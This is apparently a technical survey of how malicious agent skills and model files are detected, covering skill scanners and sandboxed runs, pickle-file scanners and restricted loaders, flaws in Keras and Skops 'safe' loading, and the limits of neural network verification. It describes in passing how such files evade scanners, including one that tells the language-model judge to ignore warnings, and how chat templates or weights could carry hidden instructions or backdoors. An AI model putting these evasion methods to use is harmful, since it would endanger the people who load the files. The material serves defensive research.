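The system in the last row combines static findings, a sandboxed run and a group of language-model agents that weigh the evidence. Truong-Le and colleagues also tested it with parts of the evidence removed. With only the skill's contents, the agents caught 54 malicious skills and raised 21 false alarms. When they also had the record of the sandboxed run, they caught 63 and raised five false alarms. Adding the static findings increased the number caught to 68, with false alarms still at five. Most of the improvement therefore came from running the skills. The comparison with Cisco's scanner is less informative, because the new system used a model with 122 billion weights for its main decisions and Cisco's scanner used one with eight billion.

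### Seven true alarms in a hundred

Most of these tests used similar numbers of malicious and harmless skills, whereas malicious skills are rare in most marketplaces. Let $\pi$ be the share of skills that are malicious, $d$ the share of malicious skills that a scanner detects, and $f$ the share of harmless skills that it flags. The probability that a flagged skill is really malicious is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f}$$

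Liu and colleagues did the survey that found 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Suppose a scanner with a 2% false positive rate, which would raise about 1,964 false alarms there, also detected 97% of the malicious skills. That would be better on both counts than any result in the table above, but it would raise only about 152 true alarms:

$$\frac{152}{152 + 1964} \approx 7\%$$

With the detection and false-alarm rates of Truong-Le and colleagues' system, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be true.

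The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common malicious skills are. At the time of Koi's audit, when 12% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious, 87% of the same hypothetical scanner's alarms would have been correct. To interpret an alarm, a customer therefore needs an estimate of the current share of malicious skills in that marketplace.

That estimate may be wrong. Liu and colleagues searched all 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns but ran only the 4,287 that matched, so their count of 157 may be too low. If the true count were ten times higher, about 44% of the imaginary scanner's alarms would be true.

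If 0.16% of skills are malicious, as measured, a scanner that detects 97% of them must flag no more than about one harmless skill in 645 for half of its alarms to be true. Tests with 50 or 60 harmless skills are too small to establish such a low rate. SkillFortify raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills, but Bhardwaj calculates that this result is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.4%, which would mean about 1,375 false alarms in a collection the size of Liu and colleagues'.

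A scanner with many false alarms can still be useful if a better test follows it. Liu and colleagues ran 4,287 skills in a sandbox, and 762 did something suspicious, which reduced the number that people had to read by more than four-fifths. Two researchers then examined the 762 by hand and confirmed 157 of them.

### Running a skill before installing it

Help Net Security reports that disguised malicious skills passed most scanners in the research that produced the sandbox tool SkillDetonate. Rewording a skill may fool a scanner, but to steal a password, the skill must still get the agent to read the password and send it somewhere, which is the behavior SkillDetonate looks for.

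Liu and colleagues' set-up shows in more detail how a sandboxed test can work:

1. Put the skill in an isolated container with fake passwords and access keys.
2. Start it through its documented commands and with requests that a language model has written to fit its description. Repeat this three to five times with different inputs.
3. Record network traffic, changes to files and requests to the operating system.
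4. Look for suspicious results, such as a fake key leaving the container or a connection that the skill's documentation does not mention.

Truong-Le and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 carry out the skill's instructions for up to five minutes. The model refused dangerous steps and recorded what it had refused. A refusal counts as evidence only if the researchers' system can trace the dangerous instruction to the skill, because a cautious model may also describe threats that are not there.

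Any sandboxed test, including SkillDetonate, misses an attack if the agent skips the instruction that starts it. If an agent follows that instruction in a fraction $x$ of runs, and the runs are independent, then $n$ runs all miss the attack with probability $(1 - x)^n$. For an instruction that the agent follows one time in ten, five runs all miss the attack 59% of the time. More runs make such a miss less likely, but they don't help detect an attack that waits for a particular date or for a file that only a real user would have, or one that starts after the time limit, which was 60 seconds in Liu and colleagues' test.

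A test can also check for the wrong kind of harm. A test that only tracks sensitive data will not detect a skill that deletes the user's files, an attack that Chen and colleagues' static scanner missed every time. Recording file changes would reveal the deletion, but someone would still have to decide whether the user wanted it.

A test that looks only for actual harm can miss malicious skills if the model running them resists attacks. Chen and colleagues ran 150 of their malicious skills with Claude Opus 4.6, with a fake secret in the container, and the secret leaked only once. Not all of those skills were trying to steal it, but a test that counted only leaks would have passed 149 of them. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the secret leaked in 12 of 236 runs on a broader set of attacks. A tester can address this problem by treating refused instructions as evidence, as Truong-Le and colleagues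 do, or by using a model that follows instructions more readily.

The software around the model also affects detection. When Zhuang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their minimal tools, 42 of the 91 malicious tasks ended with no sign of an attack or with an attack that never started. None ended that way when they ran the same model inside Claude Code, where the model blocked 56 attacks, 33 succeeded, and two runs were inconclusive. A customer who tested these skills with the minimal tools before using them in Claude Code would have first seen many of the attacks on a real machine.

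## Model files that run code when loaded

Many model files contain instructions that are exactly defined, unlike the sentences in an agent skill, so a checker can work out what a file will do when loaded. It is harder to decide whether a legitimate model would need to do it.

In memory, a model is usually a structure of Python objects, such as layers, settings and arrays of weights, although a model file could in principle be a plain list of numbers. Saving the model means converting its objects into a sequence of bytes, and loading it means rebuilding them. Python's built-in pickle module does both. The module's documentation, Python's *pickle*, warns that a malicious file can run arbitrary code when loaded, and advises people to load only data they trust.

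People load many such files from strangers. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,023 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. All were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. The survey found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories published by OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories of any age in March 2025. The two studies identified pickle files differently, but the format seems to be becoming less common among new models, while many older pickle-based models remain in use.

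### Tracing a harmless file

A pickle file is a program for a small virtual machine inside Python. Its instructions work on a stack of values, and most only handle simple ones such as numbers and text. Qin and colleagues single out three kinds of instruction that matter for security: those that *import* a function or class by name, those that *invoke* (call) it, and those that *alter* an existing object.

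The file traced below stores a table with a single weight, called "bias", set to 0.5. PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, keeps a model's weights in the same type of table. The trace leaves out a few bookkeeping instructions.

| Step | Instruction | Effect | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `GLOBAL collections OrderedDict` | Imports the class `OrderedDict`, a type of table | the class |
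| 2 | `EMPTY_TUPLE` | Adds an empty list of arguments | the class, `()` |
| 3 | `REDUCE` | Removes both, calls the class with those arguments, and adds the result | an empty table |
| 4 | `BINUNICODE "bias"` | Adds a piece of text | the empty table, "bias" |
| 5 | `BINFLOAT 0.5` | Adds a number | the empty table, "bias", 0.5 |
| 6 | `SETITEM` | Removes the text and the number and stores them in the table | the table with bias = 0.5 |
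| 7 | `STOP` | Returns the table to the program that loaded the file | nothing |

Step 1 is an import, step 3 calls what step 1 imported, and step 6 changes the result. Even this file needs all three kinds of instruction, so a checker cannot simply forbid them.

The file contains the name `OrderedDict` but none of its code. Python stores functions and classes in pickle files only by name, so the machine that loads the file must already have the code. This gives little protection, because every Python installation has functions that delete files or run shell commands. A malicious file could name one of them in step 1, and step 3 would then call it with arguments from the file, before anybody uses the model. Kellas and colleagues report that malicious files on Hugging Face have stolen passwords and opened remote connections for attackers in this way.

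The three main defences are scanning the file before anyone loads it, using a restricted loader that blocks dangerous steps, and using a data-only format, which has no instructions for importing or calling anything.

### Scanners that check names

An attack needs access to a dangerous function, so most scanners check the names a file imports. ModelScan has a *denylist* of forbidden names. Fickling has an *allowlist* of permitted names and, according to its PyPI page, works through a file's instructions symbolically instead of executing them. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines a denylist and an allowlist.

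Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) explains that a complete denylist would have to include every dangerous function in virtually every Python library. The company, which makes Fickling, uploaded a malicious file to a test repository on Hugging Face, and the scanners there passed it because its dangerous import was not on their denylists.

For an allowlist, Trail of Bits counts a name as safe only if the function or class meets four conditions:

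1. It cannot run code or cause code to run.
2. It cannot read or change the parts of an object.
3. It cannot import anything else or get hold of functions already in memory.
4. It cannot load further serialised data.

The company examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular repositories and found that most used the same few names, so a short allowlist could cover them. In its own test, the list caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the harmless ones.

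Qin and colleagues got almost the opposite result for harmless files. When they tested the scanners on PickleBench, a collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, Fickling flagged nearly all the harmless ones. They attribute this to Fickling's default allowlist, which permits only a few built-in names such as `set` and `bool`. Trail of Bits had tested a longer allowlist made for machine learning, so a customer's results depend on which list is enabled.

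| Scanner | Files scanned, of 1,051 | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1,039 (98.9%) | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 1,051 (100%) | 0.7% | 0% |

DITTO, in the last row, is Qin and colleagues' own scanner. The last two columns leave out files that a tool failed to scan, which makes some tools look better than they are. ModelScan missed seven of the 83 malicious files it scanned (8.4%) and failed to scan another nine. A customer who treated a failed scan as a pass would have let in 16 of the 92 malicious files. Rejecting every file that failed to scan would have kept out those nine, along with 209 harmless files.

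False alarms are common in practice too. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files in the survey "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models.

### Two reasons why scanners miss files

A scanner may parse a file differently from the loader. Pickle programs often come packed inside an archive, and each machine-learning library has its own rules for finding them there. If the scanner follows different rules, it may examine the wrong part of the file, or nothing at all, while the loader finds the program and runs it. All three older scanners failed on seven malicious files of this kind. Native Client avoided a similar problem in machine code by restricting the code's layout, but nobody imposes such a restriction on model files.

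The other general cause is that whether a name is harmless can depend on context. Python's `getattr` fetches a part of an object by name. YOLO files use it to rebuild the part of the network that detects objects, but an attacker can use it to reach something dangerous. If a scanner's list permits `getattr`, the scanner misses those attacks, and if the list forbids it, the scanner flags the YOLO models. What an instruction refers to can also depend on earlier steps in the file. ModelScan completed its scans of two test files that relied on this and flagged neither.

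*SafePickle* (2026) similarly criticizes existing scanners for mostly looking only at imports, and proposes a machine-learning classifier that uses more information about the file. DITTO instead reconstructs how the file uses each name.

### How DITTO reaches a verdict

DITTO examines a file in four stages:

1. It uses the library's own loader to find the pickle program, but intercepts the program before it runs. The customer must know which loader the model is meant for.
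2. It carries out the routine instructions. For imports, calls and alterations that involve names outside PyTorch's list of safe ones, it creates a placeholder that records the operation and its inputs.
3. It discards every step that has no bearing on these placeholders. On average this shortens the record by 89%, from about 255,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) to about 28,000.
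4. It gives the remaining steps to a language model, by default DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which describes how the file uses each suspicious name and answers "likely benign" or "likely malicious".

In one malicious file, only two of 258 steps were left after the third stage. They imported `eval`, a function that runs text as Python code, and called it on text from the file. In the YOLO files, the language model could determine that `getattr` only fetched a standard part of the network.

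The first two stages deal with the mismatch between scanner and loader, and they are exact as long as DITTO imitates the pickle machine correctly. The verdict is a language model's judgement, so DITTO is a scanner and not a verifier. Across three runs, it raised 20 false alarms. In seven of these alarms, the language model's verdict contradicted its own reasoning, and in the other 13 the record had too little information to show that the file was harmless. The results also depend heavily on which language model is used. DITTO made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that only ran a command to print a message.

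If DITTO's false positive rate held for all 9,544 files in the survey, it would raise about 70 false alarms, few enough for a security team to read, compared with about 2,700 for PickleScan. DITTO takes about four seconds per file and the other scanners about a fifth of a second, but the difference hardly matters before an installation.

The 0% miss rate deserves more caution. Missing none of 92 files is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%, even if future attacks resemble these. Attackers who know the tool may try different ones. Qin and colleagues report only a preliminary test of this, in which they hid a harmful command among more than 800 other steps and added text telling the language model to ignore any warnings. DITTO still flagged the file. They did not test an attacker who keeps revising a file until DITTO passes it, which a real attacker could do because the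 tool is public.

### Restricted loaders

A restricted loader checks each name when the file tries to import or call it, which makes it a runtime monitor for the safety property "the file calls only functions on an approved list". Because the check is part of loading, it cannot parse the file differently from the loader. The idea is old; Python's *3.14.6 Security*, a page from the manual for version 2.2, already explained how to limit what a pickle file could load, though it described the method as a hack.

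PyTorch's version, the weights-only loader, has been the default since PyTorch 2.6. It permits arrays of numbers, simple values and a short list of functions for rebuilding them. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files, and 219 (15.4%) contained at least one file that this loader would reject. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, switched the restriction off so that their models would load. Anyone who loads a flair model therefore has to rely on scanners again.

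PickleBall, a system built by Kellas and colleagues, makes two lists for each library, one of names that a pickle file may import and a much shorter one of names it may call. It makes them by analyzing the source code of the class that the model is supposed to belong to, to find which other classes such an object can contain and which functions Python needs to rebuild them. Loading the model requires nothing else in the file. If a file imports a name that is on neither list, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object that raises an error only when something uses it. This lets a model load if the forbidden name belongs to something irrelevant, such as leftover training records.

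PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious files in its test, but 51 of the 252 harmless models would not load. The weights-only loader also stopped every malicious file but rejected 95 harmless models. On the same files, ModelScan wrongly flagged 16 harmless models and missed nine malicious files. The two restricted loaders were therefore safer than ModelScan in this test but blocked more harmless models.

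Of the 51 models PickleBall failed on, 44 belonged to the YOLO family, and Kellas and colleagues trace these failures to inconsistent names. For example, the list might permit `yolov5.models.common.Conv` while the model file refers to the same class as `models.common.Conv`. Two other models loaded but then tried to load a second pickle file when used.

PickleBall guarantees that a file cannot call a function its model doesn't need, provided the analysis of the library's source code is correct. Python makes a correct analysis hard, because a program can add new parts to an object while it runs. PickleBall's lists of permitted imports and functions also have to cover every model the library could produce, so they permit more than any one file uses. For the newer YOLO library, PickleBall permits 1,816 imports, while the models in the test used 63. An attacker might be able to combine permitted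 functions into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but do not claim to have ruled one out.

A restricted loader is also part of the trusted computing base. In PyTorch versions before 2.6, the vulnerability CVE-2025-32434 let a malicious file run code even when the user had asked to load only the weights.

### "Safe" loading that failed

Some libraries that avoid pickle are advertised as safe ways to load complete models, including their structure. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines two of them, Keras and Skops. Keras is a neural network library with a "safe mode" setting. Skops is a library for sharing models made with scikit-learn, which covers simpler kinds of machine learning.

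Keras and Skops both store a description of the model in JSON, a text format for data. Reading JSON runs no code, but the description names Python classes and functions, which the libraries then import and call to rebuild the model. The JSON therefore works much like pickle's instructions. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, three in each library, that all let a file run arbitrary code during loading.

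Safe mode was meant to block *Lambda layers*, custom layers whose Python code is stored in the model file. Keras did not check carefully enough what else a description could name, so an attacker could make it treat an ordinary Python function as a layer. The developers responded by allowing imports only from trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. Digregorio and colleagues then found that a file could use Keras's own functions to switch safe mode off. Keras also ignored the safe-mode setting without warning when a user loaded a file in an older format.

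Skops lists the unfamiliar types in a file and asks the user to approve them. In two of its vulnerabilities, the names Skops checked and showed to the user differed from the names it then used. The third was in a documentation generator that silently switched to a pickle-based loader if the file was not in the expected format.

The developers fixed all six, but the causes are familiar. Keras trusted functions that were harmless only in their normal context, and Skops loaded something other than what it had checked. Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, because "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

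The scanners on Hugging Face did not make up for these weaknesses. Several weeks after the vulnerabilities became public, and with Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded files that exploited them. Two of the Skops files were labelled "Safe" because no scanner supported the format. Harmless Keras models with a Lambda layer that did nothing were labelled "Unsafe".

Such labels affect what people are willing to load. In a small survey by the same researchers, 53 people who had shared or loaded models rated how comfortable they would be loading somebody else's Keras model. The average rating rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when the code turned safe mode on.

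### Code outside the weights

A file that stores only weights cannot run as a model by itself. A program must define the *architecture*, meaning the arrangement of layers and the calculation each one performs. For a common design, the customer can take this program from a trusted library. If the supplier has invented a new kind of layer, the program usually comes from the supplier too, and it can do anything other Python code can. Digregorio and colleagues point out that loading only the weights moves the problem to this code without solving it.

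Some tools automatically fetch code that runs when a model is loaded. PyTorch Hub, a feature for loading models from the code-sharing site GitHub, downloads a repository and runs a script from it with a single command, without scanning the script. Hugging Face's main library also runs scripts from model repositories, but only if the user sets `trust_remote_code`. Setting it amounts to installing a source package from the same supplier, so a customer should check the script as carefully as any other plugin.

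*Chat templates* are easier to overlook. A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. The template produces this text from the messages. It is a small program in Jinja, a language with loops and conditions, and suppliers distribute it in a settings file or inside the model file. The software that runs the model executes the template whenever it prepares a conversation.

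This software therefore has to stop a template from accessing anything outside the conversation. In 2024, a vulnerability in the package llama-cpp-python (CVE-2024-34359) let a template inside a model file run arbitrary code on the user's computer, because the package executed templates without a sandbox. A sandbox prevents this, but the template still controls the text that the model receives. It could add a hidden instruction to every conversation, and a pickle scanner isn't designed to detect that. Customers can at least read the template, which is usually short, and compare it with the one that the model's original developer published.

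### What a data-only format certifies

Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, removes the instructions altogether. A Safetensors file consists of a number giving the length of the header, the header itself, and then the weights as raw bytes. For the table with one weight, the header could be:

`{"bias": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [1], "data_offsets": [0, 4]}}`

This header describes an array called "bias" that contains a single 32-bit number, stored in the first four bytes after the header. The loader checks that each array's position lies inside the file and matches the array's size, then reads the numbers. Like Keras and Skops, the format uses JSON, but its header has no field that names a function or class for the loader to call. The safety comes from limiting what the loader can do, not from using JSON.

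These checks are simple enough that a harmless file in the correct format should always pass, so Safetensors avoids the false alarms of scanners and restricted loaders. However, it can store only arrays and short text labels, so a supplier has to distribute everything else separately.

A repository that offers Safetensors files may still contain pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found that suppliers often keep the old pickle version after converting a model. They also found fine-tuned versions of recent language models with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. The customer has to make sure the software loads only the Safetensors file. If a model exists only as a pickle file, somebody has to load it once to convert it, preferably in a sandbox.

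The customer then knows that loading the weights runs no code from the file, assuming the loader has no bugs. Independent auditors have examined Safetensors, which makes that assumption more reasonable. The format's checks don't cover what the weights compute, so a file with a backdoor in its weights would pass them and load without running any code. In the toy spam filter, somebody could change the weight for "prize" from 2.1 to −2.1. The altered file would have the same header and pass the same checks, but the filter would let through messages it was meant to block.

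## What can be proved about a neural network's behaviour

To rule out misbehaviour that comes from the weights themselves, a customer would need a proof about what the network computes. Networks are easier to verify than ordinary programs in one respect. For an input of a given size, a typical network performs a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear steps, so it always stops and the halting problem does not arise. But a proof may take far too long to find, and customers often can't say exactly what they want proved.

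The usual question concerns small changes to one input. Let $f$ be the network, $x$ an input such as a photograph, and $S$ the set of acceptable outputs. The verifier tries to prove that

$$\forall x':\; \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') \in S$$

where $\|x' - x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number in the input. For a network that labels images, $S$ usually contains every output that gives the original label the highest score. Researchers call this property *local robustness*. If colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, $\varepsilon = 1/255$ allows every colour value in the image to change by one step.

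### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks alternate weighted sums with the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Consider a network with two such units and one input $x$ between −1 and 1:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

Suppose the policy is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The network computes the distance of $x$ from 0, so the true range of $y$ is [0, 1] and the policy holds.

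Interval analysis cannot prove that $y$ avoids the forbidden values. Each unit's output lies in [0, 1], so the analysis concludes that their sum, $y$, lies in [0, 2], which includes forbidden values. But $y$ could reach 2 only if $x$ were 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second, and both units receive the same $x$. The eBPF verifier rejected the safe 800-byte program for the same reason. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

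Splitting the input at 0 solves the problem. If $x$ is in [0, 1], the first unit outputs $x$ and the second outputs 0, so $y$ is in [0, 1]. If $x$ is in [−1, 0], the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs $-x$, so $y$ is again in [0, 1]. On each half, both units are *decided*, meaning the verifier can determine whether each one passes its input on or outputs 0. The network is then a linear formula, which is easy to check.

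### Too many cases

Given enough time, a verifier that keeps splitting until every unit is decided is both sound and complete for ReLU networks. But each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so $n$ of them can require up to $2^n$ cases, or about $10^{15}$ when $n = 50$. The number can be smaller because some combinations may be impossible. The small network above has two undecided units but needs only two cases, because $x$ and $-x$ cannot both be positive.

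Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that quickly solves every case of an NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them.

Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows why. To solve the puzzle, each variable must be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", is true. If true is 1 and false is 0, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ is 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. With one such unit per clause, the units add up to 0 exactly when every clause is true. Inputs between 0 and 1 could also be fractional, so the network computes a second total by adding up $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 1)$ for each variable. This term is 0 when the variable is 0 or 1 and positive for any fractional value. The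 puzzle has a solution if and only if some input makes both totals 0, so a fast verifier could quickly decide whether any such puzzle has a solution.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest that uses 100 networks built on this principle to test whether verifiers give correct answers. Half of the puzzles have a solution, and the organisers know which half.

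### Linear bounds and branching

Modern verifiers postpone splitting by using better bounds than intervals. *Bound propagation* encloses each unit between two linear formulas and carries these through the network. If a unit's input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

In the small network, the upper bounds are $(x+1)/2$ for the first unit and $(1-x)/2$ for the second, which add up to 1. With the same $\alpha$ for both units, the lower bounds are $\alpha x$ and $-\alpha x$, which add up to 0. This gives the exact range, [0, 1], without any splitting. With a poor choice of slopes, such as $\alpha = 1$ for the first unit and 0 for the second, the lower bound on the sum is $x$, which can be as low as −1.

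Even the best slopes are sometimes not enough. A network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ in two separate units and subtracts one from the other always outputs 0, but linear bounds on the separate units give [−½, ½] at best. Splitting at 0 gives exactly 0 on both halves. Verifiers therefore combine the two methods in a procedure called *branch-and-bound*:

1. Compute linear bounds for the whole region, and stop if they prove the property.
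2. Search for an input that violates the property, and stop if there is one.
3. Otherwise, choose an undecided unit, split the region according to whether its input is positive or negative, and repeat the procedure on each part.

When the bounds are tight, many parts need no further splitting, and the verifier examines only a small fraction of the $2^n$ cases.

The most successful tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which won the contest in 2025 and 2026. It improves the slopes step by step, uses each split to tighten the bounds elsewhere in the network, and does much of this in parallel on graphics processors. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report a further improvement in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). It discards parts of a region once they are known to be safe, which cut the running time by more than half on some control problems.

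### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The 2026 contest's main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks varied greatly in size:

| Network's task | Weights | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a controlled system safe | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | A safety condition holds in every state within set limits |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | Reworded sentences keep their class |
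| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | Advice obeys ten rules |
| Labelling images, with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Label survives changes of up to 1/255 |
| Labelling images in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Label survives small changes |
| Labelling images, with VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without branching, settled 1,551 (46%). Its author wrote it partly to show what someone without specialist knowledge could achieve.

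These percentages do not predict how well a verifier would do on a customer's network, because the people who proposed the problems chose them to suit the contest. For the small image transformer, they removed images on which a simple attack could succeed or that a basic verifier could handle. The number of weights does not reliably predict difficulty either. In the same network, VGG-16, a change to one pixel probably leaves most units decided, whereas a change to every pixel may leave many undecided.

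Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and fourth-placed NeuralSAT did so 94 times. There may be more errors, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and detect a false "proof" only if another tool finds a counterexample. For this reason, some test networks contain hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. Ladner and colleagues also want to require a checkable proof with every claim that a property holds, as in proof-carrying code. This would be especially useful for tools such as Vibecheck, which its developers produced in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code and which came second with no recorded errors.

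A supplier can make verification easier by training the network for it, but this usually makes the network less accurate. One network in the contest labels 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% keep their correct label under changes of up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a network with the same design labels 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. For a wider network that also had this kind of training, 14.3% of the images were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

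A supplier can also make verification harder. Relusplitter, a tool, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided units. Its makers use it to produce harder test problems, but a malicious supplier could use the same method to make a customer's verifier run out of time. A cautious customer would then have to reject the network, as it would any plugin that a verifier cannot prove safe.

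### Guarantees from random noise

*Randomised smoothing* can certify much larger networks because it needs only the labels they output. The customer adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and uses the most common label instead of the network's label for the original image. The noise added to each colour value follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma$.

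Moving the image slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the shares of the labels cannot change much. Suppose the leading label has probability at least $p_A$ and every other label has probability at most $p_B$. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the most common label then stays the same for every image within distance

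$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction $p$ of the area to its left, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

If $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, then $R = 0.5 \times 2.33 \approx 1.16$. An attacker could concentrate a change of this size in a few pixels, or spread it evenly over 3,072 colour values, changing each by about 0.021, or roughly five steps out of 255.

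The theorem is exact, but the customer has to estimate $p_A$ from samples, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the customer can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of $R \approx 1.23$. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is only about 1.9. The procedure may certify too large a radius for up to one image in 1,000.

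The guarantee applies only to the majority vote. A customer who certifies the vote but deploys the original network alone, to avoid running it thousands of times per image, loses the guarantee. The method also needs adapting for text, because adding a little random noise to a word does not produce another word.

### How far proofs about language models reach

A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, first turns each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Its *attention heads* then combine information from different tokens. Each head computes a *query* from one token and a *key* from each token it can draw on, multiplies the query by each key to get a score, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the information from those tokens.

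Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, shows that attention is hard to verify because of the multiplication it involves. If the query can vary, finding a single head's worst-case output is NP-hard even with two tokens. If the query is fixed, or if each token can change only to alternatives on a given list, an algorithm can find the exact worst case efficiently. Ataei also developed a new kind of bound and tested it on all 144 attention heads in the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The new bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than linear ones, but each covers only one head.

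In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to certify that this whole model, which has 124 million weights, would predict the same next token if every number in the embeddings changed by up to 0.002. For 45 of 50 inputs, they certified that none of the 20 leading candidates could overtake the prediction. When they included the rest of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens, they could certify the prediction for only 20 of the 50 inputs.

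These certificates cover very little. The largest change they permit is about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certified region around a sentence contains no other sentence. Zhang and colleagues call the results sound, and an extensive search on this model and a smaller one found no counterexample. However, they estimated one of the error terms from samples and doubled it as a safety margin, rather than proving a bound on it.

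Larger regions would include real changes of wording, but then the property is often false. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. Faster verifiers would not help in those cases, because no sound verifier can prove a false property.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes certificates that cover changes to the training data instead of the input. They apply to a system in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each token. If each poisoned record can affect only one model, an attacker needs many records to change a clear result. For example, if nine models vote for "block" and two for "allow", three changed votes leave the result at six to five, and a fourth reverses it. The certificate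 for that token holds for up to three poisoned records. A customer cannot add this protection to an ordinary downloaded model, because the protection depends on how the supplier trained the model.

### Where a specification exists

The policy "never writes outside its own memory" is exact and applies to any plugin. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for recognising stop signs, because it would have to define which patterns of pixels show a stop sign. Local robustness avoids this by requiring only that similar images get the same label. A network can therefore be provably robust on a stop sign that it mistakes for a speed limit sign. Proving robustness for every test image would also not rule out a backdoor triggered by a bright sticker, because the sticker changes a few pixels by much more than the $\varepsilon$ that the proof covers.

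However, some networks have exact specifications. ACAS Xu, the aircraft system in the table, uses 45 small networks to advise pilots whether and how to turn. Each network's five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. One rule is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, a network must not output "no conflict". Engineers can express this rule as ranges of inputs and a condition on the outputs, so a proof covers a whole class of flight situations and not just inputs close to one example.

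Other contest problems have equally clear rules. If a network estimates how long an aircraft part will last, its estimate should move in the right direction when the sensor readings change. A network that helps run a power grid should not exceed the limits of the transmission lines. Engineers knew these rules before the networks existed. Specifications are therefore lacking mainly for tasks such as vision and conversation, where people train a network because nobody knows the rules, although even the ten rules for ACAS Xu do not fully define good advice.

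### Networks without modules

A programmer can verify a large program one function at a time, because each function has a particular job and a short specification can stand in for its code. Training a neural network does not usually produce parts like this. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so it has no obvious specification.

Ladner and Althoff studied substitutes for language model layers, which are trained to imitate the original layers using features that are easier to interpret. They proved limits on how far the substitutes for individual GPT-2 layers could differ from the originals when the wording of the input changed. The differences were substantial and grew in later layers. Retraining one substitute with verification in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 features most active on the original input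 could be proved to stay in the top 20.

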